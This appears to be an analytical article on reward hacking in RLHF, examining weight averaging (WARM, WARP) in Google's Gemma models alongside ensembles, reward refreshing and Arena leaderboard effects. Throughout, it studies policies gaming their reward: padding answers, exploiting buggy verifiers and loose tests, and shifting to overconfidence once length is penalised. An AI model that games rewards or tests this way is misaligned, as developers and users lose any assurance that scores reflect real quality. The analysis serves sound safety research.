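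A reward model that fits these labels gives padding a bonus of log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62 points. If six reward models train on the same labels, all six learn the bonus and their average keeps it. By contrast, if only one of the six also learned to reward exclamation marks by 0.6 points, averaging would shrink that bonus to about 0.1 points, or less if WARM's simplified model is right.

The policy then trains to match the best of 16 samples. If the quality of the answers to a prompt varies with a standard deviation of one point, a padded answer outscores a concise one 67% of the time. Selecting the best of 16 amplifies this advantage, and the winner is padded 41% of the time. Two policies trained this way each pad 41% of their answers, and merging them barely changes that share. Spherical interpolation could even raise it, because it enlarges changes that the runs have in common.

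Next comes the step back towards the start. With η at 0.3, and if mixing weights works like mixing predictions, the policy keeps three-tenths of the increase and pads 26% of its answers. That looks like a near-cure, but the next round starts at 26% instead of 20%:

| Round | Padded answers at the start | Padded answers after training and merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 41% |
| 2 | 26% | 50% |
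| 3 | 34% | 59% |
| 4 | 41% | 68% |
| 5 | 49% | 75% |

The calculation uses the same reward model throughout and leaves out any general gain in quality between rounds. No single round looks alarming, since training to match the best of 16 moves the policy at most 1.84 nats from where the round began, and each step back undoes 70% of what the round added.

Suppose the fifth-round policy becomes the teacher of a smaller model. A student that imitated it perfectly would pad 75% of its answers before its own reinforcement learning began. The KL penalty in that stage wouldn't reduce the padding, because the anchor would start as a copy of the student and pad just as often. One more round of best-of-16 with the same reward model would raise the share to about 90%. Google hasn't disclosed how it trained the teacher, so it is unknown whether anything like this happened with Gemma.

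### How small steps add up

KL divergence makes this kind of drift easy to overlook. For a small change δ in a model's weights,

KL ≈ ½ · δᵀ F δ

where the matrix F measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in each direction. KL therefore grows with the square of the distance. Suppose that every round ends 10 nats from that round's own starting point. Five rounds in the same direction, with no step back, would end five times as far from the SFT model as one round does, at a KL of about 250 nats. Stepping back with η at 0.3 reduces this to about 48 nats. If the five rounds moved in unrelated directions, the total would be only about 14.

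The approximation gets worse as changes get larger, so these figures are rough. Still, an engineer who checked only the distance from each round's start would measure 10 nats every round. Rounds are most likely to move the model in the same direction when they keep exploiting the same flaw in a reward model.

WARP uses the same fixed reward model in every round. By the fifth round, this model, which was trained on comparisons of early answers, is scoring a policy that has moved well away from them. This mismatch could explain why WARP's results against Mistral's models stalled after the third round, but so could the shorter length of the last two rounds, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to computing limits. They add that iterating in this way would require repeated safety assessments to catch risks early.

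### Refreshing the reward model

The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tried this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. In each round, they used the gold model to label answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on those labels, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against the smaller model.

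The experiments varied which labels to keep, how to combine old and new reward models, and where to start the policy in each round. The options included averaging the weights of reward models from successive rounds, and using WARP's step of interpolating the policy's weights back towards their values at the start of the round. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, and keeping all the old labels alongside the new ones worked far better than the alternatives. For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every option tested.

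Restarting each round from the SFT model was robust, though it limited how far optimisation could go. The other starting points often failed to recover from overoptimisation in an early round. This is a concern for WARP, which carries part of each round's changes, including mistakes, into the next. However, the experiment used small models and a very weak KL penalty of 0.0001, so early overoptimisation may have been worse than in a careful production run.

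Averaging reward models across rounds also differs from WARM, which averages models trained on the same labels. An average across rounds mixes the newest model with older ones that were not trained on the current policy's answers.

New labels are expensive, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a way to reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but multiply the loss on each pair by

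w = [ π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) ] / [ π_SFT(y⁺|x) · π_SFT(y⁻|x) ]

where π is the current policy and π_SFT is the model that wrote the labelled answers. A pair that the current policy would be more likely to write now counts for more. Ordinary training finds the reward model that best fits the SFT model's answers, and when no available model fits human preferences everywhere, unlimited data won't make it the best one for a later policy. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the weighted loss does approach the best fit for the current policy as the number of comparisons grows.

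In practice, the weights vary enormously because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few pairs could dominate the training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 10⁴⁰ into 1.1 and makes the correction very small. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model and reset the KL anchor to the current policy.

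A separate gold model then compared the policies' answers with reference answers. The table gives win rates in per cent, and "corrections" counts how often they retrained the reward model:

| Policy and task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
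| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The gains on summaries are large, but most of them may not come from the reward model. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the KL anchor without changing the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method with two corrections reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from moving the anchor. WARP and BOND already move their anchors, so a pipeline like Gemma's might gain only the other four points or so. Even that gain is uncertain, because the ablation used one random seed, and win rates in the main Pythia 1B experiment varied by two or three points between seeds.

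Weakening the KL penalty alone didn't match the full method. A rival approach that samples new answers from the policy and labels them automatically didn't match it either. This approach won 57.1% of comparisons on the Pythia 1B summaries, a lower rate than ordinary training, and its results varied widely between seeds.

Reweighting also can't supply evidence about answers much longer than any in the labelled data. The proof covers such answers only because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so a large enough dataset would eventually include them.

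Refreshing the reward model with new labels can't remove the length bias if the raters themselves prefer padding. They would still choose it 65% of the time in the fifth round, and the reward model would relearn the same 0.62-point bonus. The Wolf experiment didn't have this problem because the gold model that labelled the answers also defined the truth, so new labels always brought the reward model closer to it. New labels from human raters can still stop the bias from growing beyond what those raters would accept. People who like 200 words better than 100 may be irritated by 600, and a developer finds that out only by showing them such answers.

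In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern with a planted bias that was correlated with better answers. Averaging reward models did not stop the bias, and retraining on new comparisons reduced it only in later rounds, with a loss of quality.

### When the reward comes from a test

For mathematics and code, Gemma 3 also trained on rewards from direct checks. These checks don't use a reward model, so WARM has nothing to average, raters' preference for long answers has no effect, and there is no reward model to go stale. The model being trained can still exploit flaws in the tests, or an answer checker that accepts a correct final number reached by faulty reasoning. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in games and showed that finished models exploit them.

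WARP can still merge policies trained on such rewards, but if they all train against the same weak tests, they are likely to learn the same exploit, much as in the padding example.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* examines one such trick. In competitive programming, a slow brute-force program can pass small tests but time out on large ones. The experimenters, most of them at Meta, trained separate policies from one SFT model, varying the input size at which each policy's reward began to ignore tests. The loosest reward ignored every test with 100 or more characters of input, and the strictest used all the tests. They then evaluated every policy on the full test sets for new problems.

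Looser rewards led to more time and memory failures, while stricter rewards led to more wrong answers. Closing the loophole changed how a 32-billion-parameter model failed on hard problems, but the share it solved stayed almost the same. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trade-off also appeared on medium problems, so it seems to arise wherever problems are near the limit of a model's ability.

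A program that runs out of time might also be wrong, which would blur the comparison. The experimenters therefore reran those programs with a hundred times as much time, and 16% to 40% of them passed every test. A language model and people then did further checks, which moved 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures into the "wrong answer" category, but the trade-off remained.

They then combined the weights of a policy trained on loose tests with those of one trained on strict tests:

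θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_loose + α · θ_strict

Values of α between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two policies and trace the same trade-off. Values above 1 extrapolate past the strict policy, away from the loose one. Extrapolating produced fewer slow programs and more wrong ones than any training run had. The share of problems solved held roughly steady from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5. It fell outside that range, mostly because the model used up its token limit without producing a usable answer.

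On the 141 problems that both policies solved, the programs written at α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict policy's. Where the strict policy's program took more than a second, they ran 1.30 times as fast on average. The model was therefore finding faster algorithms in some cases, as well as failing in different ways.

This extrapolation is more selective than WARP's step back, which shrinks everything learned in a round. The loose and strict policies differ mainly in one bad habit, and extrapolation subtracts more of it. But the developer has to know the habit in advance and be able to train a policy that has more of it. A similar subtraction might work on padding, using policies trained with and without a length penalty. Ramé and colleagues trained such a pair for WARP but only merged them.

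A merged model has only one value of α, so it also misses some problems that models with other values would solve, even though the overall solve rate stays steady. The models solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value of α, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some. With 250 attempts at each problem, a pool of five models from along the line had a success rate 3.3% higher than the best single model with the same number of attempts, although the experimenters chose the pool using the same problems.

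## Does averaging prevent reward hacking or only delay it?

If all the averaged reward models make the same mistake, averaging can at best delay when a policy exploits it. Whether averaging prevents reward hacking or only delays it therefore depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

### Why more models stop helping

Suppose M reward models score the same answer, each with an error of variance s², and r is the correlation between any two models' errors. Each error then has a common part with variance r·s², which all the models share, and a private part with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging the scores leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the private part by M:

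variance of the average = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

With s² at 1, r at 0.5 and ten models, this is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.5.

| Correlation between errors | 1 model | 2 models | 6 models | 10 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues derive the reciprocal of this quantity for a pool of models that answer yes-or-no questions. If each model favours the right answer by one point on average, with a variance of 1, a single model is right 84% of the time. Ten models would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models reach 91%, and an unlimited number reach only 92%.

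The formula is exact for averaged scores. It should hold approximately for WARM, since averaging the weights of similar reward models gives nearly the same score as averaging their scores. Weight averaging may shrink the private part further, as it does in the simplified model behind WARM, but it does not change the common part.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves a related result about the policy, again for averaged scores. Suppose a developer repeats the same training process to get more and more reward models, averages their scores and finds the best policy for a given KL penalty. That policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the process's long-run average score. The policy therefore becomes as good as one trained on the true reward if the long-run average is correct, but converges on whatever that average rates highly if it is biased.

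The theorem also gives a rate: quadrupling the number of models halves the remaining gap. But the bound contains a constant that can be as large as exp(2R/β)/β, where scores lie between −R and R and β is the weight on the KL penalty. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the constant can reach nearly five billion. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing what averaging approaches as models are added than for estimating how many models a developer needs.

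### Two experiments with ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the truth and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In some runs the experimenters reversed a quarter of the labels, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against three combinations of the five scores:

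- the mean
- the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a penalty for the variance among the five

With best-of-n sampling and proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, the plain mean and the two cautious rules all beat the average single reward model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. But with noisy labels, the policy still overoptimised the plain mean as n grew towards 12,500, causing a decline in gold score that did not occur with the two cautious rules.

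Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably.

With noisy labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the reward included a penalty for disagreement. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some of the models overrated. This is a problem for WARM, because its single score behaves much like the mean and can't support either of the cautious rules.

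The set-up favored ensembles in one respect, because the labels contained no systematic bias for all five proxies to learn. They came from the same model that defined the truth, and the reversed ones were random. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic.

A Google team pre-trained five T5 models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pre-training text. The team then fine-tuned each model five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 new answers, they chose different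 answers more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for replies from an assistant.

The team could therefore compare ensembles of five reward models that shared their pre-training with ensembles of five that didn't. The figures below are for Reddit summaries that the 3-billion-parameter models picked by best-of-n. A larger T5 reward model judged them against summaries from the SFT model:

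| Reward used for picking | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3 |
| Ensemble with shared pre-training | 87.3 |
| Ensemble with different pre-training | 90.0 |

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from the SFT model, and the judge's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose. The score fell this way most often with single reward models, and often with ensembles whose members shared pre-training. With ensembles whose members had different pre-training, it fell only when the reward models were the smallest size.

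Even these more varied ensembles didn't prevent all reward hacking. The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and rejected training answers. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the post. When models were trained for factual accuracy, their news summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims tend to contain fewer errors.

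Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The example of lists is worrying because a developer who counted lists in the preference data would have found no bias to correct.

### What WARM gives up by sharing pre-training

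WARM's reward models must share their pre-trained weights, so WARM can't use differences in pre-training, the kind of variety that helped most in the Google experiment. The best ensemble in that experiment gained 4.7 points over a single model, while the ensemble with shared pre-training gained only 2.0. WARM's Baklava variant adds some variety by starting the runs from different SFT checkpoints, but those checkpoints all come from one pre-trained model.

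Weight averaging may make up some of this loss. In WARM's experiments, a policy trained on the weight average of two reward models did clearly better than one trained on an ensemble of the same two. Neither Google team compared WARM with an ensemble whose members had different pre-training, which would be the most informative test.

A developer could also combine the methods. For example, they could fine-tune five reward models from each of three pre-trained models, average the weights within each group of five, and then average the scores of the three resulting models. Scoring an answer would take three passes instead of fifteen. Pre-training three models would cost far more than most teams would spend on a reward model, though a large company may already have several pre-trained models.

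### How WARM does in other teams' tests

WARM's best independent result comes from a Gemma model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares ways to reduce reward hacking when training the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. With an ordinary reward model, the training reward kept rising while the policy's win rate against the SFT model fell. WARM reduced this decline over one pass through the data. Five of the other methods did not prevent it, including ODIN, which learns a separate score for length and then discards it.

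WARM also did substantially better than ordinary training on two outside benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. But two methods that only transform the reward did better overall, and one of them, PAR, had the highest win rate at the end of training. Training made only a single pass through the data, so we can't tell whether WARM's policy would have declined later.

The result was worse when the preference data itself was biased. In Hahm and colleagues' study of a planted bias, the share of biased answers rose much faster during PPO with WARM than with two other robust reward models, InfoRM and RRM. All three scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones, so averaging could not cancel this error.

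The compute WARM requires may be one reason for the shortage of outside tests. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models based on Gemma 2 but left WARM out of their comparison because it requires training several reward models.

Some alternatives take less compute to train. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three separate scoring layers. In a test with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, it reached about the same gold score as an ensemble of three full reward models. It needed one pass through the training data, while each member of the full ensemble had three. Differences deeper in the network may still help, since *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles made with LoRA resisted hacking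 better than ensembles that varied only the scoring layer.

### Mistakes that current reward models share

Reward models have improved since 2023 but are still easy to fool. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one with one deliberate flaw. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then added the flaw while keeping the length and structure the same, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers averaged 1.01 times the length of the good ones, so a preference for long answers can't explain the reward models' failures on this benchmark.

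Eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models were not always more accurate. A 3-billion-parameter model was right on 82.8% of pairs and the largest model on 79.9%. One model was right only 21% of the time when the bad answer had appropriate caveats removed.

Liu and colleagues didn't test averaging, but their results by category suggest where it could help. On one kind of fake authority, the eight models ranged from 34% to 98%, so some could have corrected others. On one kind of broken reasoning, all eight fell between 46% and 79%, even though they came from several developers and base models, so averaging would probably help less there. WARM can't use the wider spread on fake authority, though, because the eight models don't share a base model.

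They propose a direct repair. A reward model's score is w · h, where h holds the features the network computes for an answer and w the weights of the scoring layer. For the pairs that fooled a model, they averaged the change in h from the good answer to the hacked one. This gives one direction for each kind of flaw, and they then reduced the part of w that lies along those directions:

w_new = w − α · P · w

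Here P projects onto the space that the directions span, and α sets the strength. Across the eight models, this raised the rate on the targeted flaws by 21.1 percentage points without retraining. The method would also work on a weight-averaged model, since that too ends in a linear scoring layer, but the developer needs examples of each flaw.

Correcting a known bias can also create a new one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per hundred tokens. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also began to express more confidence while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. They attribute this to the policy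 relying more heavily on other exploitable cues once it could no longer exploit length.

One paper proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, even if the testers know the true reward. Testers can distinguish these outcomes by testing answers from the newly trained policy and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published corrections the paper surveyed came with enough evidence to certify success.

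Averaging isn't a correction of this type because it doesn't target a single feature, but it could have a similar effect. If it weakens the cues that only one model rewards, the policy can still exploit the cues that all the models reward. The WARM experiments tested the trained policy's own summaries, which is half of what Lamparth and colleagues ask for, but an overall score can't show which habits grew. Lamparth and colleagues' warning applies more directly to WARP, where the Google team subtracted a penalty for length.

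### Can a KL penalty stop what averaging misses?

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves towards any flaw, including a shared one, but this protection falls quickly as the penalty weakens. If the reward model gives an answer an undeserved bonus of b points, the best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies that answer's odds by exp(b/β). A shared bonus of 0.1 points therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β is 0.1, and by 148 when β is 0.02. WARM did best with a weaker penalty than a single reward model did, so a developer who uses WARM with that weaker penalty removes errors unique to individual reward models but lets the policy exploit shared errors more.

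KL penalties can also fail outright when a reward model has the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues analysed. Averaging doesn't remove these errors. If one of ten models overrates a strange answer by 1,000 points, the mean still overrates it by 100. Taking the lowest of the ten scores or capping the reward would remove the error.

Light-tailed errors can also cause trouble if they depend on an answer's quality. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the most likely reason true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

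One of their examples shows how little the reward model's error needs to depend on quality for selection to fail. Answer quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for ordinary answers, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The model is right on average at every level of quality. But the errors spread wider than quality does, so nearly all of the very highest scores go to ordinary answers with large positive errors. As a developer raises the score an answer needs, average quality eventually falls back to zero, the same as with no selection.

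Averaging the scores of several such models can cure this, but only if their errors are different enough. The table gives the average quality of the answers that score above a threshold:

| Reward models | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 3 | As the threshold keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 | 0.34 | Falls to 0 |
| Ten, with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.58 | Falls to 0 |
| Five, with independent errors | 1.05 | 2.07 | Rises without limit |

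Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the standard deviation of the error from 2 to 0.89, which is less than the spread in quality, so the highest scores go to the best answers. If the errors have correlation r, the variance of the average can't fall below 4r. Once r reaches 0.25, no number of models can bring the error below the spread in quality, and averaging only slows the decline. The 0.25 threshold is specific to this example, which shows that averaging can prevent reward hacking or only delay it, depending on the correlation.

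### Lowering the reward when the model is unsure

A reward model could instead estimate its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduce PURM, which gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. It learns both from ordinary preference pairs. To judge how uncertain a score is, PURM measures how much its distribution overlaps with those of other answers:

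overlap = √( 2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)) )

If two answers have mean scores of 1 and 2, their score distributions overlap by 0.88 when both standard deviations are 1, but by only 0.04 when both are 0.2. An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with many recently scored answers. The policy trains on μ − λ·u, where μ is the answer's mean score and λ sets the size of the penalty.

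On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, PURM chose the better answer 84.2% of the time, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the mean of five, which takes five times the computation. PURM's uncertainty rose on unfamiliar material, including mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, while the disagreement among the five ensemble members stayed about the same as on familiar chat. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation that ensemble members can agree with one another far from their training data.

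In reinforcement learning, the win rate of the policy trained on an ordinary reward model peaked at around step 600 and then declined. The policy trained with PURM improved for longer and reached a higher peak than with any other method tested, including the ensembles. Sun and colleagues describe this as more steps before performance degrades, so PURM also delays the decline. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that the existing reward models in its comparison also helped only partly, reducing the number of hacked answers but remaining vulnerable.

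### What a delay is worth

None of these methods rules out reward hacking, so WARM's failure to do so is a weak criticism of it. A training run has a fixed length, and delaying the decline until after the run ends is as good as preventing it. WARM also delays the decline without increasing the compute needed to score an answer.

Averaging combines well with other defences. A developer can add a KL penalty, collect new labels, edit the scoring layer, or replace a learned score with a direct check where one exists, and still average the remaining reward models. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved results beyond what larger reward models and more data achieved, and the same may be true of averaged weights.

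It is hard to know when to stop training the policy. A developer who uses WARM still has the separate reward models and could occasionally run them all on a small sample of the policy's answers. Growing disagreement among their scores would suggest that the policy had started producing answers that the averaged model scores less reliably.

A hack that all the models reward wouldn't show up this way, so the developer also needs a judge trained differently. Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences and Google's PaLM 2, which wasn't trained on them. They found more hacking when they used PaLM 2 as the judge.

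## What do tests of the finished Gemma models show?

The experiments on WARM, WARP and BOND changed one part of training at a time. For the Gemma models Google released, outsiders have only tests of the finished product, which measure the combined effect of everything Google did. These tests show large gains from one generation to the next, but also at least one unwanted behavior that increased during post-training.

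### What human voters preferred

Google's main evidence from people comes from Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as developers do when they train a reward model, and report each model's strength as a score. The table gives the scores in Google's reports by date:

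| Date | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 1218 | – | – |
| March 8, 2025 | 1220 | 1338 | – |
| June 19, 2026 | – | 1366 | 1451 |

On the usual Elo scale, a gap between two scores translates into a chance of winning a vote:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Gemma 3's 118-point lead over Gemma 2 means it would win about 66% of the votes between them, ignoring ties. Gemma 4's 85-point lead over Gemma 3 means it would win about 62%. These are solid gains for models of nearly the same size. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B was level with Kimi K2.5 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

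The last score in the table is 233 points higher than the first, but not all of that difference reflects better models. The two gaps between models scored on the same day add up to only 203 points. Almost all of the other 30 come from Gemma 3, whose score rose by 28 between the two reports although its weights stayed the same. Google DeepMind called the March 2025 score preliminary, but its margin of error was only about 9 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

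A Bradley-Terry model determines only the gaps between scores, so the operators must fix one model's score. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes holding an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 to keep the scale the same from one period to the next. A model's lead over Mixtral still depends on who votes and what they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Google had worked particularly on Gemma 3's performance in those languages, so if the trend continued, Gemma 3 could have gained on Mixtral simply because the prompts changed.

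The operators also retire models but keep their old results in the calculation. Singh and colleagues simulated four models that faced one kind of task at first and mostly another kind later. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. By their count, the operators had quietly stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired.

Ranks are even harder to compare than scores. Gemma 3 27B shared ninth place in March 2025 and ranked 157th in June 2026, although its score was higher by then. Most of that fall must be due to newer, stronger models. Part of it may be due to a change in method, since Arena now gives every model its own rank instead of letting models with close scores share one.

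### Large gains in mathematics, with too many possible causes

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma 2 27B scored 55.6 and Gemma 3 27B scored 89.0. Even the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 75.6. Scores at the 27B size rose much less on other tests, from 20.4 to 29.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and only from 9.2 to 10.0 on SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts.

It's unclear how much of the 33-point gain on MATH came from weight averaging, because Google also changed the architecture, the pre-training data and the use of teachers between the two generations. Gemma 3 was also rewarded directly for correct answers in mathematics, which makes math scores an especially poor measure of WARM's effect. And Google had already averaged policies for Gemma 2, so both models in the comparison used some form of weight averaging.

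The jump from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was even larger. On the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, Gemma 3 27B scored 20.8% and Gemma 4 31B scored 89.2%, or roughly 6 and 27 of the 30 problems. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gain, because Google DeepMind stopped collecting pre-training data in January 2025, before the contest. Artificial Analysis (2026), an outside tester, also found a big difference on its own index of several tests, where Gemma 3 27B scored 10 points and Gemma 4 31B scored 39.

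The thinking mode probably accounts for much of the AIME gain. The model card, Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*, labels the older model "no think", so the comparison is between a model that writes out long reasoning and one that doesn't. The smallest Gemma 4 gives a hint of how much this matters:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B (2.3 billion effective parameters) | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 89.2 |
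| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 80.0 |
| MMLU Pro (exam questions) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 85.2 |
| MMMLU (exam questions in many languages) | 70.7 | 67.4 | 88.4 |

The small model has less than a tenth of Gemma 3 27B's parameters but beats it in mathematics and programming, where working through a problem helps most. It loses on the exams, which depend more on stored knowledge. Pre-training and architecture must have improved too, because even with thinking off, Gemma 4 31B retrieved 79.5% of the target texts from very long inputs in one test, while Gemma 3 27B retrieved only 8.6%.

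The use of weight averaging doesn't explain the gain either. Gemma 4's "similar" recipe may still include WARM and WARP, in which case both models had them, or Google may have dropped them, in which case the gain came without them. A better version of averaging could have contributed, but nobody outside Google can tell how much without a post-training ablation.

### Is Arena another proxy?

Arena scores and reward model scores both estimate what people prefer. Tuning models to do well on Arena could therefore cause the same problem as over-optimizing a policy against a reward model.

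Voters respond to style. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the leaderboard, recalculated the ranking while controlling for answer length and for the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. Arena describes the effect of style on scores as strong. With the controls in place, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This limits what we can learn from Arena about reward hacking in Gemma. If Google's raters and Arena's voters both like long answers with plenty of bullet points, a policy that learned to pad its answers would do well with both. Google's reports don't include style-controlled scores for Gemma.

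Developers can also raise their Arena scores by picking among variants. Singh and colleagues found that Arena let some companies test several unreleased models at once and publish only the score of the one they released. This is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

If each variant's measured score is its true strength plus noise, the highest of N scores is, on average, higher than that variant's true strength. To see how much the noise matters, Singh and colleagues submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

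LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer could still benefit from the noise by publishing the higher score. Margins of about 20 points correspond to a standard error of about 10, so the best of ten identical models would score about 15 points too high.

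The operators argue more convincingly that this bonus fades as new votes come in after release. They estimate it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero. They also dismiss a simulation by Singh and colleagues that found gains of up to 100 points, because the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, and the experimenters chose that difference. The objection seems fair, as Singh and colleagues give the gain in their own paper as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

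New votes don't remove the other effect of selection, which is that the developer releases whichever variant voters truly like best. The operators, quoted in The Decoder, call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That is true as long as those preferences reflect quality, but the effect of style on the ranking suggests that they do so only in part.

Selection among private variants seems a minor concern for Gemma. Most of Google's ten variants were Gemini models, and Singh and colleagues observed only one private test involving Gemma 3. They may have missed some, since they sampled battles only on the main leaderboard. But Gemma 3's score rose as votes accumulated, whereas a score inflated by lucky selection should fall.

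Access to Arena's data is harder to dismiss. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all Arena data, against 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. To find out what such data is worth, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the company Cohere three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge:

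| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

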